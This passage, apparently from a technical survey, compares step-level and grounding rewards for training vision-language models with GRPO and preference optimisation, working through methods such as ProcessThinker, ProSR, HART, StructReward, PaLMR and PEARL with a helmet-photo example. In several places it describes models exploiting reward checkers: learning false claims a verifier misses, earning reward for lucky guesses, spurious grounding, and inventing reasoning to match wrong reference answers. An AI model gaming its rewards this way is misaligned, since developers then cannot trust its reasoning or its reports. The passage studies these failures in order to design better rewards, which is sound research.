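A checker can also select the training examples. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and a 38-billion-parameter checker scores them. Each response's score is a weighted sum of its average step score and the score of its final answer. A program then pairs responses whose scores differ by at least a set amount. After training on about 20,000 pairs, the model writes new responses for the next round.

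The checker learned from 100,000 solutions labelled by counting successful continuations and 100,000 labelled by GPT-4o, which rated each step as good, neutral or bad. A neutral step, one with minor flaws, counted as correct only if the final answer was right, so the GPT-4o labels also depended partly on the outcome.

Chen and colleagues first trained their models to imitate 300,000 examples of structured reasoning, then ran three rounds of preference training. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

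| Model | Before training | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, 8B | 52.1 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| InternVL2.5-MPO, 8B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 73.4 |

Preference training added 3.4 and 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues report that step-level evaluation worked better than judging answers alone, but these gains include the effects of both. The gains do show that a model can improve over several rounds against a fixed checker. However, the model adapts to the checker's scores only three times, between rounds, whereas in GRPO it can adapt after every batch. It therefore has far fewer chances than in GRPO to learn which false claims the checker misses.

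## Step rewards that need no region labels

Annotating regions and training a step checker both take a lot of work before fine-tuning can begin. Some researchers instead build step rewards from material they already have, mainly an image, a question and the correct answer.

A bad step that still leads to the right answer is a good test of these rewards. Suppose the worker in the helmet photograph wears a red helmet, and the model correctly answers yes in two rollouts. In the first, it falsely writes that the helmet is yellow. In the second, it examines an irrelevant stack of pipes.

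### Paying for steps that lead to the answer

*ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model directly for the share of continuations that succeed from each step, the same measure used for VisualPRM's labels.

They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer questions about videos. The model first imitated 19,000 solutions that a larger model had rewritten with tags around each step. Then, during GRPO, it wrote four responses per question. It also restarted each response from the end of every step, up to the sixth, and wrote four continuations from each point:

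step score = continuations that reach the right answer / 4

process reward = average of the step scores

Suppose a response has three steps, and four, three and two of the four continuations sampled after each step succeed. The step scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the process reward is their average, 0.75. A response with a wrong answer can still earn credit for a good start. When training used only this reward, a response that averaged below 0.5 earned nothing and lost a small bonus for writing more steps.

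| Training | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 65.6 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 56.3 |
| Imitation | 58.8 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 60.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 61.7 | 67.5 | 27.9 | 74.6 | 57.9 |
| Imitation, then process reward | 63.3 | 68.5 | 31.7 | 75.4 | 59.7 |

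The process reward beat the outcome reward by an average of 2.2 percentage points, but it required generating far more text. With six steps per response, it needs 96 continuations per question. If all steps are equally long, these contain about as much text as 40 full responses, in addition to the four sampled under both rewards. A fairer baseline would have used the outcome reward alone with about 44 responses per question. Wu and colleagues describe the extra computation as the method's main limitation and add that the reward can be noisy.

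Both bad steps pass this test. The false colour scores as highly as it does in VisualPRM's labels. Examining the pipes also passes, because the model still has the whole photograph and can find the helmet there. *SCAN* (2025), which analyses such labels for text-only models, explains that they estimate how likely the model writing the continuations is to reach the right answer. A stronger model can recover from worse steps. In ProcessThinker, the model writes its own continuations, so bad steps can earn higher scores as it improves.

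### Comparing reasoning with and without the picture

In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning changes when the picture is missing. They first had Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking imitate 22,000 short solutions to spatial questions, then trained it with GRPO and rewards for the answer and format. Both before and after GRPO, the model answered 480 questions twice, once with the real images and once with blank images of the same size.

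GRPO raised the model's accuracy with blank images from 36.9% to 53.5%. After training, the model gave the same answer with and without the images on 57.9% of questions, up from 38.5%. The researchers call this spurious grounding. The model's reasoning mentions objects and positions, but it can produce much the same reasoning without seeing them.

They also found a problem they call tail instability, in which the model's uncertainty about the next token rises towards the end of its reasoning. They measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. The rise was noticeable in 17.9% of responses after GRPO, compared with 0.4% before.

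ProSR adds a penalty for each problem. For the first, the model writes one extra response per question with a blank image. A program stretches or compresses the entropy curves of the real and blank responses to the same length and scales each to sum to 1, so that only their shapes matter. It then calculates their similarity:

*s* = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the curves)

For example, the curves (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) differ by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so *s* is 0.6. If both responses give the same answer and *s* exceeds 0.4, the reward falls by 0.1 × (*s* − 0.4) / 0.6, which is about 0.03 here. The second penalty, also at most 0.1, applies when average entropy is higher in the last 30% of the reasoning than in the middle 40% by more than a small margin. A correct answer earns 1, so these penalties mainly affect the ranking of equally correct responses.

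| Training | Average accuracy on five spatial benchmarks | Right answers with blank images | Same answer with and without images | Late rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.8% | 36.9% | 38.5% | 0.4% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 64.0% | 53.5% | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| The same plus the blank-image penalty | 67.1% | – | 43.8% | 10.8% |
| The same plus the entropy-rise penalty | 66.4% | – | 52.3% | 5.3% |
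| The same plus both (ProSR) | 69.3% | 32.1% | 33.8% | 0.2% |

ProSR's average accuracy was 5.3 points higher than plain GRPO's. About 70% of this gain came from two of the five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 88.6% on MindCube-Tiny and from 58.4% to 64.3% on SPAR-Bench. Both belong to collections that also supplied training questions, although the test questions were separate. Gains on the other three benchmarks ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 points.

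The blank-image penalty compares where the model is uncertain, not what it writes. All correct rollouts for a question give the same answer, so either all or none match the blank response's answer. If they match, the penalty favours the rollouts whose entropy curves least resemble the blank response's, whether or not their descriptions are more accurate. Li and colleagues describe their measures as practical proxies, not direct causal measurements.

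ProSR could penalize the model for calling the helmet yellow if it wrote "yellow" out of habit and would reason in much the same way about a blank image. If the model looked at the helmet and misjudged its colour, ProSR probably wouldn't penalize the false description, because that description depends on the image. ProSR probably also wouldn't penalize the model for looking at the pipes if the model then finds the helmet in the full photograph.

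*Evidence-RL* (2026) argues that removing the whole image shows only whether a model uses the image, not whether it uses the relevant part. Its method hides one region at a time by replacing the region's visual tokens with the average of their neighbours. It then measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes, compared with hiding other regions of the same size. A correct answer earns half the usual reward if hiding the proposed evidence has only the same effect as hiding the other regions, and the full reward plus a small bonus if the effect is much larger.

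The proposed regions come from COCO, a dataset with boxes around everyday objects. The method therefore needs object labels, but nobody has to mark which object matters for each question. The method can lower the reward for an answer that doesn't depend on the worker, but it doesn't check the description of the helmet. With this reward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 67.1%.

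### Requiring the evidence to be enough on its own

When a model crops the image as it reasons, another model can judge the crops. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge crops from DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. They measured relevance by asking GPT-4o whether the crops supported the model's answer. To measure sufficiency, they had GPT-4o answer the question from the crops alone and compared its answer with the correct one. On V*, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators in about 90% of cases on both measures.

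They also tested whether the crops affected the answer. In one experiment, they replaced each crop with a different part of the photograph. In another, they kept the crop but had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the written reasoning. The table covers only responses in which the model zoomed. The last row shows the researchers' own model, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the reward described below.

| Model | Correct answers on V* | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops | Change in accuracy with wrong crop | Change in accuracy with wrong text |
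|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0% | 50.0% | 59.4% | −1.0 points | −13.1 points |
| Pixel Reasoner | 87.4% | 26.2% | 41.0% | −1.6 points | −8.2 points |
| Sufficient-component model | 91.1% | 61.3% | 75.9% | −3.7 points | −17.8 points |

DeepEyes gave two fewer correct answers out of 191 when the crops were wrong, and 25 fewer when the text contained mistakes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to rewards that encourage zooming without checking what the crop contains.

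Their remedy borrows an idea from epidemiology, the sufficient-component cause. This is a set of conditions that is enough to produce an outcome and has no superfluous part. The reward asks the same of a crop:

reward = answer + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × minimality

During training, a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, tries to answer from the crops alone. Sufficiency is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Minimality is the average number of image tokens in the group's crops divided by the number in this rollout's crops, capped at 2. If the group averages 400 image tokens, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens adds 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 to the reward, and one of 800 tokens adds 0.25. An insufficient crop of any size adds nothing.

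The researchers trained the same starting model separately with each of four rewards and measured the resulting models' crops on V*. The total cropped area can exceed 100% of the image because a model can crop more than once.

| Reward | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops | Total crop area as share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 20.0% | 28.8% | 15% |
| The same plus a bonus that encourages zooming | 3.7% | 7.9% | 8% |
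| Answer, format and sufficiency | 25.7% | 58.1% | 199% |
| Answer, format, sufficiency and minimality | 61.3% | 75.9% | 4% |

Without minimality, the model learned to select the entire photograph as its crop, usually twice. The bonus for zooming produced the worst evidence, worse than having no bonus.

The full reward improved the crops much more than the answers. On V* overall, the finished model scored 91.1%, compared with 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner, the main baseline. On HR-Bench, another test with high-resolution images, it led by only 0.8 points on 4K images and 1.4 points on 8K images. Across models and tasks, the researchers found no consistent relationship between accuracy and either relevance or sufficiency. Even after this training, wrong crops led to only seven fewer correct answers out of 191, probably because the model could still see the full image.

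This reward would catch the crop of the pipes, because the crop doesn't show whether the worker is wearing a helmet and the larger model is instructed to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information. The reward would miss the false colour, because the larger model receives the crop but not the sentence describing it.

### Withholding the full picture

*HART* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test without a separate judge. The model receives a downscaled copy of a high-resolution image and outputs the coordinates of the area it needs. A program crops this area from the original, and the model has to answer from the crop alone. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

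The researchers first measured how much this helps on 4,042 questions with annotated regions. They removed yes-or-no questions to reduce lucky guesses, and counted a location as correct if a box covered more than 30% of the annotated area. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given the full image, 1,057 of its 2,895 correct answers (36.5%) came with a wrong location. When it was given only the crop, the share fell to 502 of 2,332 (21.5%). For InternVL3-8B, the share fell from 63.8% to 55.9%.

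A correct answer is therefore better evidence of a correct location when the model sees only the crop, but it is far from proof. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have guessed. In others, the crop may contain enough evidence even though it covers less than 30% of the annotated region.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret, since the model may have chosen the right region and misread it. HART therefore gives correct answers more weight in training. It multiplies each rollout's advantage by

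1 + 0.6 × (reward − average reward of the group)

If half of the rollouts in a group are correct, the correct ones get a weight of 1.3 and the wrong ones 0.7. When the answer is correct, HART also relaxes the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Because training without the full image lowers accuracy, a final stage of supervised fine-tuning gives the model the whole image again.

On TreeBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the right region in 51.0% of cases after ordinary GRPO and 75.4% after HART's version. With supervised fine-tuning added to both, accuracy was 38.5% for GRPO and 43.7% for HART, a difference of about 21 questions. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, accuracy was 58.1% for GRPO and 62.4% for HART. Like the sufficient-component method, HART improved region-finding much more than accuracy.

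Neither the 30% coverage measure nor HART's reward penalizes oversized boxes, but Yang and colleagues also report IoU results and conclude that localization improved.

HART discourages the crop of the pipes, but less reliably than a judge that can decline to answer would, because a lucky guess still earns the reward. A wrong remark about the helmet's colour does not lower the reward if the crop shows the helmet.

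### Why sufficient evidence can be false

A reward can check whether the evidence is sufficient to support the answer without checking whether it is true of the picture. This matters most when the evidence is text, because a model can make up a sentence, whereas the pixels in a crop come from the picture itself.

Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, train a model to write down the visual details needed to answer a question. A second model, which never sees the picture, has to answer from this text:

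reward = correct answer × no leaked answer × repetition penalty

The first two factors are 1 or 0. The second is 0 if the text simply gives away the answer, and the third lowers the reward for repetitive text. Suppose the model guesses that the worker is wearing a helmet and writes, "A yellow hard hat covers his hair." The reader can correctly answer yes and the text earns the full reward, even though the helmet is red.

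The researchers favoured training questions that are hard to answer without the picture. This makes a wholly invented description less likely to succeed, because the model would already have to know which answer the description should support. It doesn't prevent errors in details that don't affect the answer, such as the helmet's colour in this example.

Real pixels can also be misleading. If the photograph contains two workers and the model crops the wrong one, a judge may see a helmet and correctly answer yes. The crop is sufficient for that answer, but it shows nothing about the person in the question.

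*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) reduces the problem for written evidence by converting the evidence back into image regions. The model quotes passages from a document, and a program matches each quote to a block on a page. A judge then scores images of these blocks, rather than the quotes themselves, for relevance and coverage, so a fluent quote matched to the wrong block receives a low score.

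### Matching steps from existing solutions

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, compare the model's intermediate results with those in an existing solution. For each training question, they take one solution from VisualPRM's dataset and keep only the steps labelled correct. The model has to mark the result of each step, such as a length or an angle, so that a program can find it. The program compares numbers, formulas and short texts in order, and uses each reference step at most once:

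step reward = matching steps / steps in the rollout

total = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × answer + 0.75 × answer × step reward × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

Format, answer and consistency are each 1 or 0, and consistency is 1 when the last step's result equals the final answer. A rollout that scores 1 on each, with three of its four steps matching, gets a reward of 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 × 1.15, or about 1.00. The same rollout with no matching steps would get 0.35. A rollout with a wrong answer gets at most 0.10.

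Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 54.4% for Qwen3-VL-2B, from 60.3% to 64.4% for the 4B model, and from 66.2% to 70.6% for the 8B model. But these gains are over the original models, not over versions trained on the outcome reward alone. The complete method also includes imitation and exercises in judging and correcting solutions. The ablations remove some of these exercises but never the step reward, so the step reward's contribution is unknown.

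StructReward is the only one of these methods that could directly catch the false colour. If a step's reference result is "red" and the model gives "yellow", the step earns nothing. A step about the pipes would also fail to match. However, the program ignores the explanation around each result, so it misses false remarks there.

The reference can also be wrong. Given how VisualPRM's steps were labelled, "yellow" could have received a positive label. StructReward would then reward the false colour and give no credit for the true one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid solution can also lose credit if it follows different steps from the reference.

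The formula doesn't penalize a response for leaving out reference steps, because it divides by the number of steps in the rollout, not the number in the reference. A response whose only step gives the correct final answer gets a step reward of 1 if the reference includes that result. A careful four-step solution with one unmatched step gets 0.75.

### What the different checks cost

The table compares the additional work during training and how each reward treats the two bad steps, assuming the final answer is right.

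| Method | Additional work per question | Red helmet called yellow | Look at the pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessThinker | up to 96 continuations for 4 rollouts | passes | passes |
| ProSR | 1 blank-image response for 8 rollouts | caught only if the reasoning barely depends on the picture | usually passes |
| Sufficient-component method | up to 8 checks by a 72-billion-parameter model for 8 rollouts | passes | caught |
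| HART | a second turn in every rollout | passes | caught unless the model guesses correctly |
| StructReward | matching of short results | caught if the reference has the right colour | caught |

ProcessThinker generates by far the most text, about 11 times as much as the rollouts alone under the equal-length assumption. ProSR adds only about 12.5% to the text of the rollouts. The sufficient-component method generates little extra text, but its judge has about ten times as many parameters as the model in training. With 128 questions per batch and eight rollouts each, the judge may have to check as many as 1,024 responses.

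StructReward needs no additional model to calculate rewards, although it doesn't report how much time this saves. VisualPRM had already done much of the work by labelling the reference solutions. Reusing those labels takes little work, but training on new questions would require new reference solutions.

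## Combining step rewards with the answer reward

A developer who scores both the steps and the answer has to combine the two scores into one training signal. The simplest way is to add them, as TreeVGR does with its box and answer rewards. The main alternative is gating, which rewards a correct answer only if the response also passes the step check. Adding the scores still rewards a lucky guess for its correct answer, while gating withholds that reward if the guess fails the check. The two rules also differ in how much damage a faulty check can do.

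### One group under both rules

The table shows four rollouts for the helmet question, one for each combination of good or bad grounding and right or wrong answer. Under addition, a rollout gets one point for a correct answer and another for good grounding. Under gating, it gets a point only if it has both.

| Rollout | Grounding | Answer | Answer only | Addition | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
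| A | good | right | +1 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| B | bad | right | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | good | wrong | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | bad | wrong | −1 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Addition no longer reinforces the lucky guess in B, but only because grounding is worth as much here as the answer. If good grounding earns half a point, B's advantage is +0.45 and C's is −0.45, so training still favours the lucky guess over the careful look that ended in a mistake. (Perceval's token-level penalty has a similar limit, since it weakens the credit for a false claim in a correct response but never reverses it.)

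Gating gives no reward to the lucky guess, but it also gives none to C, where the model found the worker and only misjudged the helmet. Training then discourages C's correct box as much as D's wrong one. It still favors correct boxes on average, because a rollout can't get any reward without one. In this group, the two rollouts with correct boxes have an average advantage of +0.58, and the other two average −0.58.

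Gating's main weakness is that the model gets no learning signal from a group in which no rollout is both well grounded and correct. Such groups are common while the model is still bad at grounding. If 5% of its rollouts meet both conditions, 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of 16 will contain none that do. For example, if all four rollouts in a group look in the wrong place but three still guess the right answer, every reward is zero and so is every advantage. The answer reward alone would have given each correct guess an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Adding the rewards lets the model learn even from a group in which every answer is wrong, provided some rollouts are better grounded than others.

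### What the theory of reward shaping allows

Adding rewards for intermediate progress is an old technique called reward shaping, and it has a well-known risk. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a program that learns to ride a bicycle to a destination and earns extra reward for staying balanced. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward for arriving, so the program may learn to ride in circles.

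Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means its probabilities for the next token. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does adding a reward that depends on a potential, a number Φ assigned to each state. For a language model, the state is the image, the question and everything written so far. The added reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

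Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

(If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, Φ(*s′*) is multiplied by the same discount.)

Summed over a complete response, these differences cancel, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one. All responses to a question start from the same state, and the final potential is set to zero, so the differences add the same total to every response to that question. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that such rewards preserve the ranking of all policies by total reward, not only which policy is best.

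In the helmet case, suppose the potential rises by 1 once the model has written a correct box. The model then gains one point for the box and loses it when the response ends. Because the point arrives before the answer reward, it can speed up learning in an algorithm that credits each step separately. But the basic form of GRPO scores each rollout as a whole, so the gain and loss cancel out and the bonus has no effect.

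An ordinary grounding bonus isn't of this kind, because the model keeps the point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless something more is known about the task. For example, if a model could always be both right and grounded, the bonus would be harmless, because the same policy would maximize both rewards. The bonus can change which policy is optimal when the model has to trade correctness against grounding.

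Consider a policy X that answers correctly 75% of the time and is grounded 40% of the time, and a policy Y that is right 70% and grounded 80% of the time. With a bonus of weight *w* for grounding, their expected rewards are

X: 0.75 + 0.4*w*

Y: 0.70 + 0.8*w*

Y earns more when *w* exceeds 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125. The weights in use are often larger. TreeVGR gives the box reward the same weight as the answer reward, and PreciseDoc-Reasoner gives it a quarter of the answer reward's weight.

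Gating also favours Y. X is both right and grounded at most 40% of the time, while Y is both at least 50% of the time, because its rates of 70% and 80% must overlap by at least that much. If accuracy drops, a developer can lower *w*, but a strict gate has no such weight. Whether the reversal is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone who needs to check the model's evidence may well prefer Y even though it is 5 points less accurate.

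*Look Before You Reason* caps the total reward at 1. Its additional rewards can raise the score of a partly correct response, but the cap keeps a well-grounded wrong answer from outscoring a correct one. However, a fully correct answer already earns 1 without any grounding, so the cap also removes any incentive to prefer a grounded correct answer to a lucky guess.

### PaLMR's gate

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, use a strict gate for written reasoning:

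reward = visual score × (0.9 × answer + 0.1 × format)

All three scores are 1 or 0, so a response that fails the visual check earns nothing, whatever its answer.

The visual score comes from comparing each rollout with a reference response. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash describes each image in at least 150 words, listing objects, attributes and relationships, without access to the question. The researchers also select one of the base model's responses as the reference. During training, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B receives the question, the description, the reference and the rollout, but not the image. It picks the response that fits the description better, and the rollout scores 1 if picked. The program shuffles the order of the two responses because such judges often favour one position.

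Li and colleagues had the judge compare responses because judging them one at a time worked well only for responses that were already essentially correct. When comparing, the judge agreed with people on more than 88% of 100 responses. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. All the responses were to geometry problems, so agreement could be different for photographs.

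A comparison also can't show that a rollout is free of visual errors. A rollout that misreads one detail can pass if the reference misreads two. If both are accurate, the judge has to decide on other grounds, such as the helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail mentioned in its instructions, so an accurate rollout can lose and receive no reward.

The researchers trained models on 4,728 questions about charts, geometry, science and everyday scenes. The table compares the percentages of correct answers for PaLMR and plain GRPO on the same data.

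| Model and training | MMMU | HallusionBench | MathVerse, vision only | MMStar | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 53.3 | – | 34.0 | 56.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, PaLMR | 53.9 | – | 38.8 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 57.8 | 66.7 | 45.9 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PaLMR | 59.3 | 70.9 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, GRPO | 64.0 | 70.1 | 49.7 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
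| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, PaLMR | 66.8 | 71.5 | 51.3 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 64.6 | 75.3 | 60.8 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, PaLMR | 65.3 | 75.2 | 60.0 | 72.6 | 78.3 |

The 7B model gained the most on HallusionBench, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.9%. This fits the purpose of the gate, because the benchmark includes visual illusions. Accuracy on MathVista fell from 74.1% to 73.8%, or about three questions out of 1,000. All these figures measure answer accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the model's descriptions became more truthful.

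The benefit almost disappears with Qwen3-VL-8B. Li and colleagues attribute this to the references, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Once the model being trained is clearly better than the reference, nearly every rollout beats it, so the gate is always open and the method becomes plain GRPO. Stronger references might restore the effect, but the developer would have to replace the references as models improve.

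Li and colleagues also tested two softer rules on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One is a weighted sum, with 0.2 for the visual score, 0.7 for the answer and 0.1 for format. The other rewards the answer and format as usual and adds 0.5 if the response is both correct and visually faithful. The table shows the reward each rule gives the four rollouts above, assuming correct format, and the model's average accuracy on the four benchmarks in this comparison (all those in the previous table except HallusionBench).

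| Rule | A: good, right | B: bad, right | C: good, wrong | D: bad, wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum | +1.24 | +0.69 | −0.69 | −1.24 | 61.4% |
| Bonus for right and faithful | +1.37 | +0.54 | −0.96 | −0.96 | 61.6% |
| Gate | +1.72 | −0.65 | −0.42 | −0.65 | 61.9% |

As expected, accuracy rises as the credit for the lucky guess falls, but the rules differ by at most one percentage point and their order changes between benchmarks. On MathVerse, both softer rules score higher than the gate, at 48.1% and 48.2% against 47.5%. Li and colleagues also report that MathVerse accuracy rose steadily during training with the gate but fluctuated with the other two rules. They think the softer rules let the model bypass the visual check in favour of answers that score well without it.

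### When the verifier is wrong

The comparison so far assumes that the verifier always judges grounding correctly. The next table shows how a single verifier error changes the advantages of rollouts A to D. Under addition, grounding is worth one point.

| Verifier's mistake | Addition: A, B, C, D | Gating: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Rejects A's good grounding | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
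| Accepts B's bad grounding | +0.90, +0.90, −0.30, −1.51 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Rejects C's good grounding | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | no change |
| Accepts D's bad grounding | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | no change |

Under gating, mistakes in judging the grounding of a wrong answer don't matter, because a wrong answer gets no reward either way. But if gating wrongly rejects the only good rollout in a group, the group provides no training signal. If the rewards are added instead, that rollout loses its grounding reward but keeps its answer reward, so training still reinforces it.

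If a verifier errs at random in a share *e* of cases, the average reward under a gate is 1 − *e* for a grounded correct answer and *e* for a lucky guess. At an error rate of 12%, these averages are 0.88 and 0.12, so grounding still clearly raises the reward. At 40%, they are 0.60 and 0.40, and a grounded correct answer gets no reward two times out of five. When the rewards are added instead, verifier errors also shrink the average reward difference between good and bad grounding, but a correct answer always adds exactly one point.

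An experiment by Li and colleagues roughly matches these two error rates. When they stopped the judge from writing out its reasoning before each verdict, its agreement with people fell to about 60%. The 7B model trained with this judge scored 57.3% on MMMU, below the 59.3% with the judge that wrote out its reasoning and slightly below the 57.8% of plain GRPO. Writing out the reasoning lengthens a training step from 400 to 546 seconds, compared with 397 for plain GRPO. A strict gate seems worth using only with a verifier good enough to justify that much extra training time.

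Errors also come from the reference material. Li and colleagues report that exact matching penalizes valid descriptions that use different words, such as "cyan" for "blue". They also see a benefit in strictness. Some synthetic training questions have wrong reference answers, and a model rewarded only for its answer can learn to invent reasoning that leads to them. The gate tends to withhold the reward in such cases.

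### Testing perception before the question

PEARL applies its gate to a whole question instead of a single response. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) motivates the method with the finding that ordinary GRPO greatly reduced reasoning mistakes on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, but left the number of perception mistakes almost unchanged.

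Before training, GPT-4.1 turns each question and its answer into a checklist of simple questions about the image, with short answers that a program can verify. For the helmet photograph, the checklist might ask how many people are visible and what the person on the left has on his head. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The model answers the entire checklist five times, without writing any reasoning.
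2. Each attempt scores the share of checklist answers that are right. The average over the five attempts is the perception score *P*.
3. If *P* is zero, the model doesn't attempt the main question in this round.
4. Otherwise, it writes five responses to the main question, and GRPO calculates their advantages as usual. The program multiplies each advantage by *P* or by 0.5, whichever is smaller.
5. The checklist attempts also train the model directly, as a second objective with a weight of 0.1.

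The gate in step 3 is very easy to pass, because with four checklist questions, one right answer out of 20 is enough. Most of the effect comes from the multiplier in step 4, which reduces the update to a tenth of its maximum size when *P* is 0.05. The multiplier is the same for every score above 0.5, so a model that gets 40% of the checklist answers wrong still learns from the main question at full strength.

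PEARL multiplies the advantages of all responses to a question by the same number, *P*, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a correct answer grounded in the image. With a *P* of 0.3, advantages of +1 and −1 become +0.3 and −0.3. The multiplier only reduces how much the model learns from images that it reads badly. The checklist also tests the model in separate responses, so a model could identify the worker's headgear correctly there and then fail to use it when reasoning about safety.

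Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding one part at a time, and averaged the results over six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| The same plus a direct reward for the checklist | 45.8 |
| The same plus looser filtering of questions and no penalty for diverging from the reference model | 46.7 |
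| The same plus the gate and multiplier (PEARL) | 47.9 |

The gate and multiplier account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points gained over GRPO, slightly less than the direct checklist reward does. They raised the MathVerse score from 47.8 to 50.8 but lowered LogicVista from 54.0 to 51.9. When Zhang and colleagues set the checklist reward's weight to zero, the average fell to 44.8, close to plain GRPO. Withholding updates from a model with poor perception apparently helps little unless training also improves its perception. More weight wasn't better either, with averages of 46.2 at a weight of 0.5 and 45.2 at 1.

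The content of the checklist mattered more than its length. When GPT-4.1 wrote its questions from a detailed description of the whole image, it produced more of them, but the average was only 45.5. Many of those questions presumably tested details irrelevant to the main question.

Unlike PaLMR, PEARL still improved on GRPO with Qwen3-VL-8B, by 2.4 points. PEARL's checklist has fixed answers and doesn't compare the model with a weaker one. However, the baseline was weak, since plain GRPO lowered the model's average from 62.0 to 61.1, while PEARL raised it to 63.5. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which they describe as strict for models that tend to write long solutions.

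### Scoring a box only in the right image

In some tasks, a later step counts only if the earlier ones succeed. For example, if five cameras photograph a building site and the question is about a worker who appears in only one picture, a box drawn in another picture is wrong even if its coordinates happen to match the annotation.

*MG-Thinker* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards choosing the right image before it rewards drawing an accurate box. The model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasons about several images, names one and draws a box in it. Choosing the right image earns one point, and the program compares the boxes only if that choice is correct. An IoU of 0.9 or more earns another full point, an IoU between 0.1 and 0.9 earns a reward equal to the IoU, and anything lower earns nothing. Correct format adds a small amount.

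Choosing the right image earns 1 point with a useless box and 1.6 with a box whose IoU is 0.6. Choosing the wrong image earns 0 regardless of the box. This avoids the worst problem of a strict gate, because a model that can't yet draw good boxes still gets a point for choosing the right image.

Once every rollout in a group chooses the right image, the point for that choice cancels out of the advantages, and only the boxes affect them. If the boxes are all good too, the model learns nothing more from that question. Huang and colleagues found many groups with almost identical rewards, and the questions that produced them changed as the model improved. Their training method therefore favours groups in which the rewards vary, relaxes this requirement over time, and works through the selected groups from the highest average reward to the lowest.

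On MIG-Bench, a test of locating objects across several images, the finished model put 76.7% of its boxes in the right place, compared with 73.3% after plain GRPO and 71.2% before reinforcement learning. The figure was 75.6% without the selection of varied training groups and 74.8% without the ordering of groups. None of these comparisons removes the condition on the box reward, so the condition's contribution is unknown.

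### Keeping the scores separate

Summing rewards has a further drawback in GRPO, because different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) first analysed this problem for text-only models in *GDPO*. In a group of two rollouts, if one fails both the answer and the grounding check and the other passes only one of them, their advantages are −1 and +1. If the second rollout passes both, its lead doubles from one point to two. But GRPO divides by the spread of the summed rewards, which also doubles, so the advantages stay the same.

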